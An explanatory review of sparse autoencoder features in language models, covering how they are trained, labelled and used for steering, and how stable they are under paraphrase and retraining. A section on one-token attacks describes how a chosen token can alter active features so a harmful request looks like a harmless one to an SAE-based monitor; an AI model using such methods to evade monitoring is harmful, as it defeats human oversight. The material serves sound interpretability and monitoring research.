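# Sparse autoencoder features in language models: how fragile they are, and whether they can support controllable logical reasoning

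## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how it is used

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a short list of active features. Many of these features seem to match concepts people recognise, such as the Chinese language or excessive flattery. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute, use SAEs to monitor what a model is processing and sometimes to change what it writes. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces the method from small language models in late 2023 to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 in 2024.

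### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, written h below.

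Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The attention part of a layer moves information between tokens, and the other part, the MLP, works on each token separately. The running total is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever a layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. This makes tampering easy, because a researcher can also add a vector, and the later layers will process it along with the rest.

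If you rotated the whole space of the residual stream and adjusted the weights to match, the model would behave identically. So there is no reason to expect an individual number in the residual stream, such as the 17th, to mean anything by itself.

### Superposition

Individual neurons inside the MLP can also respond to unrelated kinds of text, although the rotation argument doesn't apply to them because each has its own activation function. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 such neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

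Elhage, Hume and colleagues had already offered a likely reason in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones along directions that were no longer at right angles. They call this representation of more features than dimensions superposition.

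Features interfere with each other when a network represents more of them than it has dimensions. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. If features rarely occur together, a network can cut off such small values as noise and gain more from the extra features than it loses to interference. Each neuron then contributes to many directions and responds to many unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues showed this in toy networks and said they did not know how much of it carries over to real ones.

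Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent neurons from mixing concepts by training models with very few active neurons, down to one at a time, but the neurons still mixed concepts. They explain this with an example in which one on/off neuron must represent four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for only one feature and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two, so training favours the mixed neuron. They concluded that it was better to leave the model as it is and decompose its activations afterwards.

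### Training the autoencoder

An SAE does this with two steps. The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Each row of W_enc gives one feature a score, which is high when the activation points in a similar direction to the row. The function φ sets most of the scores to zero. Each column of W_dec is a feature's decoder direction d, so the rebuilt activation is b_dec plus the sum of each active feature's value times its direction. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) prefer "latent" for a learned entry and keep "feature" for the concept that the model supposedly represents. The distinction is sensible because a learned entry is only a candidate for a concept,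 but most of the literature uses "feature" for both.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss over a very large number of activations, while the language model itself stays fixed:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises lists with many nonzero values, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Raising λ leaves fewer nonzero values but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The penalty is needed because recovering 65,536 values from 4,096 numbers (the sizes for Qwen3-8B) has no unique answer unless nearly all of the values are zero.

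The standard SAE loss rewards only rebuilding the activation and has no term for what the language model does next. Bricken and colleagues treat this as an advantage because they can use a feature's effect on the output as an independent check. McDougall and colleagues, however, fine-tuned some of their SAEs on the model's predictions as well.

The activations an SAE rebuilds are far from perfect, and they leave out part of what the model uses. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the real activations with the rebuilt ones, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

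### Where the cutoff lies

SAEs differ mainly in the function φ, which decides which features are active. Suppose four features get the scores below.

| Feature | Score | ReLU | TopK with k = 2 | JumpReLU (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 (1.0) |
| B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 (1.5) |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 (0.6) |
| D | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0.8) |

ReLU, the original choice, sets the cutoff at zero for every feature. This leaves too many small positive values, so the loss includes an L1 penalty, the sum of all the values in z. The penalty depends on the size of the values as well as their number, so it also shrinks values that should be large. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature whose score is high when its concept is present and low, but still sometimes positive, when it is absent. ReLU lets the low positive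 scores through as false positives. Lowering the offset removes them but also reduces every true detection by the same amount.

A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores for each token and drops the rest. It needs no penalty because k sets how many features are kept. The cutoff falls between the k-th score and the next one down, so it varies from token to token. Feature C might score 0.9 in two sentences but be active in only one, because the other features' scores differ. In the table, B's score is 0.2 higher than C's.

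Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and scores below it become zero. The penalty is based on the number of active features, regardless of how strongly they activate. A tiny change in a threshold does not change this count, so training has to use an estimated slope near the cutoff. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU rebuilt activations at least as faithfully as TopK for the same number of active features.

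Both designs are in current use. *Qwen-Scope* uses TopK SAEs with k set to 50 or 100. McDougall and colleagues use JumpReLU SAEs with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million features, and they target 10 to 150 active features.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names. People, or more often other language models, name them afterwards by looking at the texts on which each feature is most active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline for doing this. The researchers first ran 10 million tokens of text through the model under study and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then showed Llama 3.1 70B forty snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description. A scoring model used the description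 to predict which other snippets would activate the feature. The researchers estimated that writing the descriptions cost $200 per million features.

The quality of a label depends heavily on which snippets are used. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the top examples tends to produce specific labels that miss much of what the feature responds to, while sampling evenly across all activation strengths can produce labels too vague to be useful. *SAGE* (2025) also argues that labelling in a single pass works poorly for features with several unrelated triggers.

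*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses fourteen snippets per feature, ten of them random, so a label can also score well when it is only roughly right. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Under an earlier scoring method, an explanation that covered every "stop" still scored high.

### Reading, writing and steering

Reading a feature means using its value to detect a concept. Writing to it means changing the model's activation along the feature's decoder direction to produce an effect. Bricken and colleagues said that in a good decomposition, a person should be able to understand both what activates a feature and what it does downstream, and the two should agree. But the labelling procedure above tests only reading. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to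 reputation, even though the texts that activate it have no simple description.

*Qwen-Scope* gives one illustrative case in which the same feature worked for both reading and writing. A Qwen3 model answered an English prompt and drifted into Chinese partway through. The researchers ranked the features active on the faulty answer and found a strong one for Chinese (reading). They then suppressed it during generation, and the answer stayed in English (writing). When there is no faulty answer to start from, a common way to find a feature is contrastive selection. Researchers average each feature's value over texts that have some property and over texts that lack it, then pick the features with the largest gap. The gap is evidence about reading, even when researchers plan to use the feature for writing.

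Changing the output in this way goes by the name of steering, and the basic formula is short:

h′ = h + α·d

Here d is the decoder direction and α the strength. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. With three numbers in place of 4,096, let h = (2, −1, 0.5) and d = (0.6, 0, 0.8), a direction of length 1. The activation's component along d is 2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6. Steering with α = 5 gives

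h′ = (2, −1, 0.5) + 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (5, −1, 4.5)

and the component rises to 6.6. With α = −1.6 the result is (1.04, −1, −0.78), and the component is exactly zero.

A second feature has the encoder row (0, 0.6, 0.8) and no offset. Its score on the original activation is −0.2, so it is inactive. After the push with α = 5, its score is 3.0. This side effect occurs because the feature's row overlaps with d, and superposition makes some overlap unavoidable.

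The push was also large, increasing the activation's length from about 2.3 to 6.8. A given α can only be interpreted relative to the length of the activations, which varies widely between models. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured an average length of about 1,577 at the layer they steered in Qwen3-1.7B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, so they used strengths of up to 1,000 on Qwen and 10 on Llama.

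### "Fragile and passive"

Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025) write in *ActivationReasoning* that SAE features are "fragile and passive". They are introducing a system that applies logical rules to detected features, so they have a reason to stress what plain features lack. But if they are right, anyone who wants to build controllable reasoning out of SAE features has a serious problem. "Fragile" can mean at least three things, so the claim has to be made more specific before it can be tested.

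Fragility may mean that the active set, the features with non-zero values for a given input, changes when the wording changes but the meaning does not. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that one well-chosen token can change which features are active while barely changing the model's own activations. This kind of fragility would make the features unreliable for reading what the model represents.

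The dictionary may also be unstable, so that a second training run yields different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that SAEs can function well without reproducing the same features. A feature would then depend partly on the particular training run, and a label worked out for one SAE might not match any feature in another.

A feature could pass the first two tests and still be a problem for steering, because the model's response to adding it can be hard to predict. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3-1.7B with a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" on the basis of the texts that activated it most. Without steering, the model produced disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature at a strength of 500 made the model answer in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, not always coherently,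 and at 1,000 the disclaimers disappeared.

The criticism that features are "passive" is simpler, and readers can check it against the equations. The decoder adds up the contributions of the active features, and no term in it lets two features produce a third. The features interact only under TopK, where they can displace each other from the active set. Helff and colleagues give the example of an SAE with features for bridges, San Francisco and the USA, but none for the Golden Gate Bridge. Even if all three are active on the same sentence, the SAE returns three separate entries. Only later layers of the language model, or rules added from outside, can combine them.

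## How changes of wording alter which features are active

A feature that stands for a concept should stay active when the same content is reworded. If it doesn't, it is a poor detector of that concept, even if its label fits the texts that activate it most strongly.

### Feature sensitivity

The usual labelling procedure starts from texts that activate a feature, so it cannot reveal texts that should activate it but don't. Feature sensitivity is the probability that a feature active on one text is still active on another with the same meaning, so more of these misses mean lower sensitivity.

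Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used generated text to estimate how reliably a feature activates on text similar to its known examples. For each feature, they collected 15 short snippets that activate it and showed them to GPT-4.1-mini without any label. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new snippets of the same kind. For example, a snippet about the price of a rare watermelon might lead to one about a watermelon-eating contest. They then counted how many of the ten new snippets activated the feature.

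Most features had high sensitivity. On JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, mean sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of a million. Some features with good labels had low sensitivity. In one of the million-feature SAEs, 82 of the 1,347 tested features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9 were active on half of the new snippets or fewer. To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had simply written bad snippets, human annotators compared 62 snippets that had failed to activate their feature with the originals. They rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of snippets that did activate the feature.

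These averages come from an easy subset of features, though. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 activating snippets in 2 million tokens, and features that were often inactive on their own snippets after these were shortened to about 21 tokens. These filters removed 51% of features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. On 112 smaller SAEs from SAEBench, removing the features that failed on shortened snippets raised mean sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Removing them is reasonable because a feature that depends on long context will be inactive on a short snippet whatever the snippet is about. But detecting something like a reasoning strategy probably requires such features.

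The test is also less demanding than a real paraphrase. The new snippets mention watermelons because the old ones did, so the word that activates the feature usually stays and only the text around it changes. A paraphrase keeps the whole message but may replace any word, including the one that activates the feature.

### The cutoff and the active margin

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used real paraphrases in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. GPT-4o paraphrased short texts, and the researchers checked by hand that the meaning was the same. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of each text and ran the SAE on that average, so each text has a single list of active features.

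How safely a feature sits among the k that a TopK SAE keeps depends on its active margin:

m_i = a_i − c_i

Here a_i is the feature's score and c_i is the k-th highest score among all the other features. A feature with a positive margin is in the top k. Suppose k = 2 and the scores shift slightly when someone rewrites the text:

| Feature | Score on original | Active margin | Score on paraphrase | Active margin |
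|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.95 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.05 | 0.1 |

No score has moved by more than 0.15, but C has replaced B on the list of active features. Anyone who reads only this list would think that one concept had vanished and another had appeared.

A feature can also become inactive even if its rank stays the same. Huang and colleagues' SAEs apply a ReLU after selecting the top k features, so a selected feature is still inactive if its score is zero or less. This matters when k is large, because the k-th highest score is then often negative.

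By definition, a feature leaves the top k when its margin shrinks by more than its original size. Experiments can measure how large the shifts from ordinary paraphrases are compared with typical margins. Huang and colleagues sorted features into eight equal groups by their margin on the original text. On the paraphrase, 94.1% of features in the group nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 44.7% in the fifth group, where margins were roughly 0.9 to 1.3, and 0.6% in the group farthest from the cutoff.

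I would not take the 94.1% at face value.

The eight groups together hold 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 text pairs, so they appear to include features that were in the top 128 with a score of zero or less and were therefore never active. A more cautious statistic is the chance that a feature that dropped out had a smaller margin than one that stayed. A value of 0.5 would mean no relation. The chance was 0.728 at layer 8 and between 0.747 and 0.850 at six other layers, so the margin helps predict which features drop out, but far from perfectly.

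### Why better reconstruction came with less stability

Developers who scale up an SAE usually enlarge the dictionary and raise k at the same time. Huang and colleagues varied them independently, training SAEs at every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of k, with three training runs for each. They focused on rare features, which they define as those active on between 0.5% and 5% of tokens.

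| Setting varied | Values | Mean sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Active budget k | 32 / 64 / 128 | 0.645 / 0.591 / 0.497 |
| Dictionary width | 3,072 / 6,144 / 12,288 | 0.575 / 0.589 / 0.570 |

So k had a large effect, while width had almost none. Reconstruction showed the opposite trend, with error falling from 1.35 to 0.89 at the largest width as k rose.

Raising k from 32 to 128 lets the SAE describe an activation with 96 more features, all scoring below the top 32. Each extra feature removes a little of the remaining error, which lowers the training loss. But scores further down the ranking are closer together, so a tiny shift is more often enough to change which features are kept. The last feature kept scored less than 0.01 above the first one rejected in 10% of texts at k = 32 and in 54% at k = 128. The loss has no term for whether the same features are active on a paraphrase,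 so training does not discourage these swaps.

The same numbers may have a less worrying explanation. Raising k makes a feature active on texts that match it weakly as well as those that match it well, and rewording is most likely to turn the feature off on the weak matches. The average would then fall even if the strong matches stayed as stable as before.

Crowding at the cutoff cannot be the whole explanation either. When Huang and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 10 million tokens instead of 200,000, reconstruction error fell from 1.51 to 0.88 and the share of close calls at the cutoff fell from 66.5% to 54.0%. But rare-feature sensitivity also fell, from 0.793 to 0.585.

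Huang and colleagues' figures do not clearly show that the loss of sensitivity is specific to rare features, as their summary says. Between the smaller setting (width 3,072, k = 32) and the larger one (width 12,288, k = 128), sensitivity fell by 6.5 points for rare features and by 6.6 points for features active on 5% to 50% of tokens. It remained high, at 0.998 and 0.956, only for common features, those active on at least half of all tokens. The larger SAE had just 24 of these, and features active that often are unlikely to stand for any specific concept. The averages also exclude about 74% of the features that were ever active, because these were active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens.

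Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. In their tests, sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew wider, rose slightly with the number of active features, and had almost no correlation with how often a feature is active (−0.06). The two results may be compatible. Each of Tian and colleagues' tests was based on 15 snippets, including the 10 that activated the feature most strongly, so the new snippets probably activated it strongly too, well above any cutoff. Huang and colleagues also counted weak activations. If this explanation is right, raising k makes a feature less reliable mainly on text that activates it weakly.

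### Training features to keep their rank

If thin margins cause the drops, the obvious remedy is to widen the gap at the cutoff. Huang and colleagues tried this and it went badly: reconstruction error quadrupled, many features were never active at all, and sensitivity fell further. They had more success with a method they call pairwise rank stabilization, which leaves the gap alone and penalises a feature for losing its place. The extra term in the loss is

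L_rank = λ · mean of max(0, γ − (a_i(x′) − B(x′)))

The mean covers every feature i that is active on the original text x. Here a_i(x′) is the feature's score on the paraphrase x′, and B(x′) is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cutoff on the paraphrase, taken over eight features in the chosen setting. The term is zero if the feature's score exceeds that average by at least γ = 0.01. Otherwise training raises the feature's score or lowers the scores in that average.

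| Training method | Rare-feature sensitivity | Texts with a gap under 0.01 | Reconstruction error | Features ever active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.585 | 54.0% | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Widen the gap at the cutoff | 0.428 | 26.8% | 3.584 | 73.2% |
| Make whole active sets agree | 0.655 | 53.7% | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Pairwise rank stabilization | 0.707 | 54.4% | 0.888 | 96.7% |

Huang and colleagues chose the settings on the same texts that produced this table, so they repeated the comparison on 856 new texts. Sensitivity on the new texts rose 8.8 points, from 0.467 to 0.555. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it rose 1.7 points from an already high 0.929, and on Gemma 2 9B it did not rise (0.647 before, 0.639 after). Huang and colleagues point out that Gemma's cutoff was much less crowded, with a gap under 0.01 on only about 18% of texts, so the method had less to fix.

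Much of the improvement on GPT-2 seems to come from features being active more often in general. As a control, Huang and colleagues measured how often a rare feature active on one text was also active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text. This rate rose from 45% with standard training to 51% after the repair, while retention on the true paraphrase rose from 69% to 75.5%. The gap between the two hardly changed (24 versus 24.5 percentage points). However, a separate audit found that false positives on unrelated text stayed low.

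The 45% figure is surprising because these features are active on at most 5% of individual tokens. Averaging activations over a whole text probably makes different texts' activations more similar than those of their individual tokens. Most people who use SAEs read features token by token, so Huang and colleagues' exact figures may not apply to their work.

### Learned thresholds and added adjectives

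In a JumpReLU SAE each feature has its own threshold, so a higher score on another feature cannot make it inactive. The margin is the feature's score minus its threshold. Huang and colleagues tested one public SAE of this type, with about 16,000 features, on Gemma 2 9B. Of the tenth of active features nearest their thresholds, 61.8% became inactive on the paraphrase, compared with 1.5% of the farthest tenth. Over all 9,174 cases, the rate works out to about 24%. Features can therefore switch off even when they don't compete for places. Any rule that turns a continuous score into "active" or "inactive" will produce switches near the cutoff.

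In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found similar instability when they only added adjectives before a noun, for example changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel". Between 20% and 60% of the features active on the noun typically switched off, and the share grew with each adjective. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun's features should have stayed active, with features for the colour added to them. The pattern was broadly the same for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and for JumpReLU, TopK and ReLU SAEs. TopK SAEs limit the number of active features, so new features can displace old ones, but this explains only part of the TopK result and doesn't apply to the other two types, which have no such limit.

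An SAE can represent a combined input using mostly the features that its parts activate separately. Bolik and colleagues found this when they trained SAEs on artificial activations made by adding known directions together. Real activations evidently don't combine so simply. In "yellow shovel", the attention layers mix "yellow" into the vector for "shovel" before the SAE receives it, and the result need not be the old vector plus a separate colour component.

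Bolik and colleagues warn that adding adjectives is only one kind of change and that their numbers may not apply to paraphrases. An adjective changes the meaning a little, so some change in the active features is reasonable. But adding one colour word deactivates a fifth or more of the noun's features, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the active features are a list of the concepts present.

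### One token chosen to mislead

A monitoring system that relies on features has to handle attempts to fool it as well as ordinary rewording. Li and colleagues measured how much one deliberately chosen token could change which features are active.

The experiments used pairs of unrelated texts, such as a harmful request and a harmless one, and changed the first text by replacing one token or adding one at the end. The words "The previous sentence is about" were then appended, and the SAE features were read at the final token. The measure of similarity between two texts was the concept-overlap ratio, the share of the k most active features that the texts have in common, where k is the number of features active on the second, unrelated text. If k is 60 and 15 features appear in both top-60 lists, the ratio is 0.25.

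Population-level tests aimed to change the set of active features as a whole. The chosen token had to move this set either away from the original set or towards that of the unrelated text. Other tests required the token to switch a single feature on or off.

The main results come from a JumpReLU SAE with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B. A one-token change cut the overlap with the original text's active features to between 20% and 30%. When the change was meant to imitate an unrelated text, it nearly doubled the overlap with that text's features. More than 60% of the individual features selected for testing could be switched on or off, rising to about 90% in the tests that only switched features off. These figures are averages over every position in the text, so they don't depend on finding one vulnerable word. Li and colleagues found similar trends on Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3 8B with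 a TopK SAE.

The attack failed consistently only when it tried to switch on the features with the lowest values on a text. Li and colleagues suspect that many of these features are dead, meaning that no input activates them. They also picked well-labelled features from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, and found single tokens that switched them off even on texts that normally activate them strongly.

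#### Did the model's own representation change?

If the chosen token changed what the model itself represented, the SAE features should change too. Li and colleagues checked for this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations to detect one concept each. The four probes detected harmful requests, business news, positive sentiment, and topics from art or the humanities, each with at least 90% accuracy on the original texts. On the altered texts, the rate of missed detections rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. So these concepts were still easy to detect from the activations after most of the active features had changed.

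This is good evidence that the SAE features overstated the change, but a probe for "harmful or not" can give the same answer while many finer details differ. The comparison is also uneven, because Li and colleagues chose the tokens to change the SAE features and only afterwards ran the probes. A token chosen to change the probe's output might have done so, so the control doesn't establish that probes are safer than SAE features against an attacker.

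#### Ordinary synonyms

Li and colleagues also ran a test without an attacker. GPT-4.1-mini made 50 versions of each text, replacing one word with a synonym in each version. The overlap with the original set of active features fell to between 66% and 73% for both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, but none of the selected individual features switched on or off.

These two findings are consistent because of how Li and colleagues selected features. They chose the features with the highest values on the text to switch off and those with the lowest to switch on. Both groups are far from the cutoff, so the roughly 30% turnover must have happened among the other features, and the overlap ratio counts a barely active feature the same as the strongest one. One would expect this pattern from Huang and colleagues' result for margins.

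### Does a changed active set mean that features are fragile?

Li and colleagues conclude that SAE features are fragile and, without further processing, may be ill-suited to monitoring. Their argument needs the altered text to mean nearly the same as the original, and they have no direct measure of meaning. They count token edits instead, on the assumption that

L₁ · d_x ≤ d_c ≤ L₂ · d_x

where d_x is the number of edits between two texts, d_c is the difference in meaning, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants.

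Neither side of this inequality holds up well. An exact paraphrase can have many edits and d_c = 0, which breaks the left side for any positive L₁. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in "The drug is safe" takes one edit and reverses the message, so L₂ would have to be so large that the right side would allow one edit to change the meaning by almost any amount. The texts were also short. Some of the news headlines had only five tokens, so one token was a fifth of the text. The probes partly make up for these problems by showing that the topic survived, and the synonym test doesn't depend on a strange token, so both results are stronger evidence than the edit count.

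The overlap between active sets is only a rough guide to meaning. Bolik and colleagues compared this overlap with human judgements of how typical an item is of its category, such as whether a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. For most categories, the correlation was around zero. A fall in overlap from 100% to 70% therefore can't be read as a 30% change in meaning.

#### Features that should follow the wording

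Some features should change when the wording does. For example, a feature for the word "purchase" is working properly if it becomes inactive when "buy" replaces that word. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, says that a feature for a word need not stay active when that word is replaced. It recommends that each test hold constant whatever the feature's label describes. By that standard, a single sensitivity figure for a whole SAE is hard to interpret, because it mixes features for meaning with features for spelling, punctuation and style.

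There are probably many features of the second kind. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features that don't reappear when researchers retrain an SAE often have labels about surface form, such as letter patterns, capitals and punctuation. The reverse problem also occurs. For example, inserting cue words into a text can activate a feature that supposedly detects reasoning.

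The sensitivity to form may come from the language model itself. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compared text in scripts such as Devanagari with the same text in Latin letters. In Gemma 2 2B, the two versions shared few of the SAE features associated with the language, and the same was true of the model's raw neurons. An SAE that had the same active features for both versions would fail to capture a real difference inside the model. However, romanised text may be an unusual input for some languages. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) argues that Serbian allows a cleaner test because people actually write it in two scripts.

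This complicates stabilising features by training. Pairwise rank stabilization applies to every feature active on the original text, so it also pushes features for particular words to stay active after a rewrite removes them. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a more selective method, which divides the dictionary in two and adds a loss term that makes the "high-level" features similar on neighbouring tokens and different across unrelated texts. The remaining features are free to follow individual tokens. The loss term targets stability within a passage, so a feature could be steady from one token to the next and still change when someone rewrites the passage. But the same division would also suit training on paraphrases.

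#### Information that remains after a feature switches off

When a feature goes inactive, its information may still be present in the scores before the cutoff. In the example with k = 2, B's score fell from 1.1 to 0.95, which is still visible before the cutoff is applied. Bolik and colleagues found this in real models. In the middle layers, roughly 60% of lost features had been active earlier in the model's computation. Of the lost features that had been active on the noun in earlier layers, about 80% had scores close to zero, and few had strongly negative scores.

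A feature may also be inactive because a more specific one has taken over, which researchers call absorption. For example, a general "mathematics" feature may fail to activate on a text about algebra because an "algebra" feature is active instead. The SAE still represents the topic, and Lamsiyah and colleagues cite absorption as a reason not to assume that information is absent when a feature is inactive. Absorption doesn't seem to explain most of the losses from added adjectives, though, because Bolik and colleagues saw similar loss rates in SAEs designed to reduce it. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the features that dropped out in their experiments correspond to concepts that a person would recognise as lost.

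A monitor that watches a single feature will still miss a text if rewording has moved the information to other features. How often this happens depends on what the feature is used for. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) selected features for five personality traits by comparing texts that express a trait with texts that don't, then repeated the comparison after a language model had paraphrased all 500 pairs for each trait. The selected features still passed the test, which required a feature to be active on at least 80 more texts with the trait than without it. The conscientiousness feature was active on 349 texts with the trait and 20 without it, while the openness feature was active on 208 and 113. These features can detect a tendency across hundreds of texts, but the openness feature would miss more than half of the individual texts that express openness.

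## Whether retraining finds the same features, and whether they beat simpler detectors

Training an SAE starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines them. Two runs with different seeds can learn different features even if the model, the data and every other setting are the same. This matters when someone retrains the SAE, compares results with another team's, or wants to claim that the language model itself uses a feature. It doesn't affect someone who keeps using one saved SAE, because its features stay the same.

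### Matching features from two runs

Features have no natural order, so number 12 in one SAE may correspond to number 9,000 in another. Researchers match them by direction, using the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to 0. The usual threshold for treating two features as the same is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, which is generous. If you steer with a direction that has cosine 0.7 with the one you wanted, a push of size 1 moves the activations 0.7 in the intended direction and about 0.71 at right angles to it.

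The simplest rule pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, but then two features can end up with the same partner. Suppose A1 and A2 come from one run and B1 and B2 from another:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

A1 and A2 are both nearest to B1, but the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 (1.65, against 1.20 for the alternative). The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment for thousands of features.

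Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of separately trained SAEs twice, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on the small open model Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no partner in any of the other eight.

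The overlap fell as the dictionary or k grew, and it rose with longer training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Under the same strict definition, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's.

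Anyone who retrains an SAE should check that a label fits the nearest feature in the new dictionary before copying it there. In one pair of features from *Diminishing Returns*, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one label was about medical topics and the other was about mathematical expressions and code.

### Unstable features in a shared subspace

An average overlap doesn't tell you which features will reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimated this for individual features by training 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This looks much better than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the test was easier because it compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either nearly always or nearly never, and the balance depended on the type of SAE:

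| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Reappear in at least 95% of runs | Reappear in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Raising k improves reconstruction but makes features less reproducible, much as it made them less stable under paraphrase. JumpReLU explained as much variance as TopK with k = 80 and had a third as many unstable features, though it used more active features. With longer training, the unstable share in the main TopK setting fell before levelling off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

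When a feature fails to reappear, the new SAE may have missed the information or described it with different directions. Suppose one run finds three features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a second run finds

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3

These three directions are also at right angles and span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between any feature in the first run and any in the second is 0.67, so none of them passes the 0.7 threshold.

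*Unstable Features* gives evidence that this happens in real SAEs. The unstable features of one run lie mostly in a subspace that also fits the unstable features of other runs. In an artificial test with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane, the SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while those in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 25%. In GPT-2, however, the shared subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so even a random direction would have over half its squared length inside it. The result makes it less likely that unstable features are pure noise, but it doesn't offer a small, nameable replacement for them.

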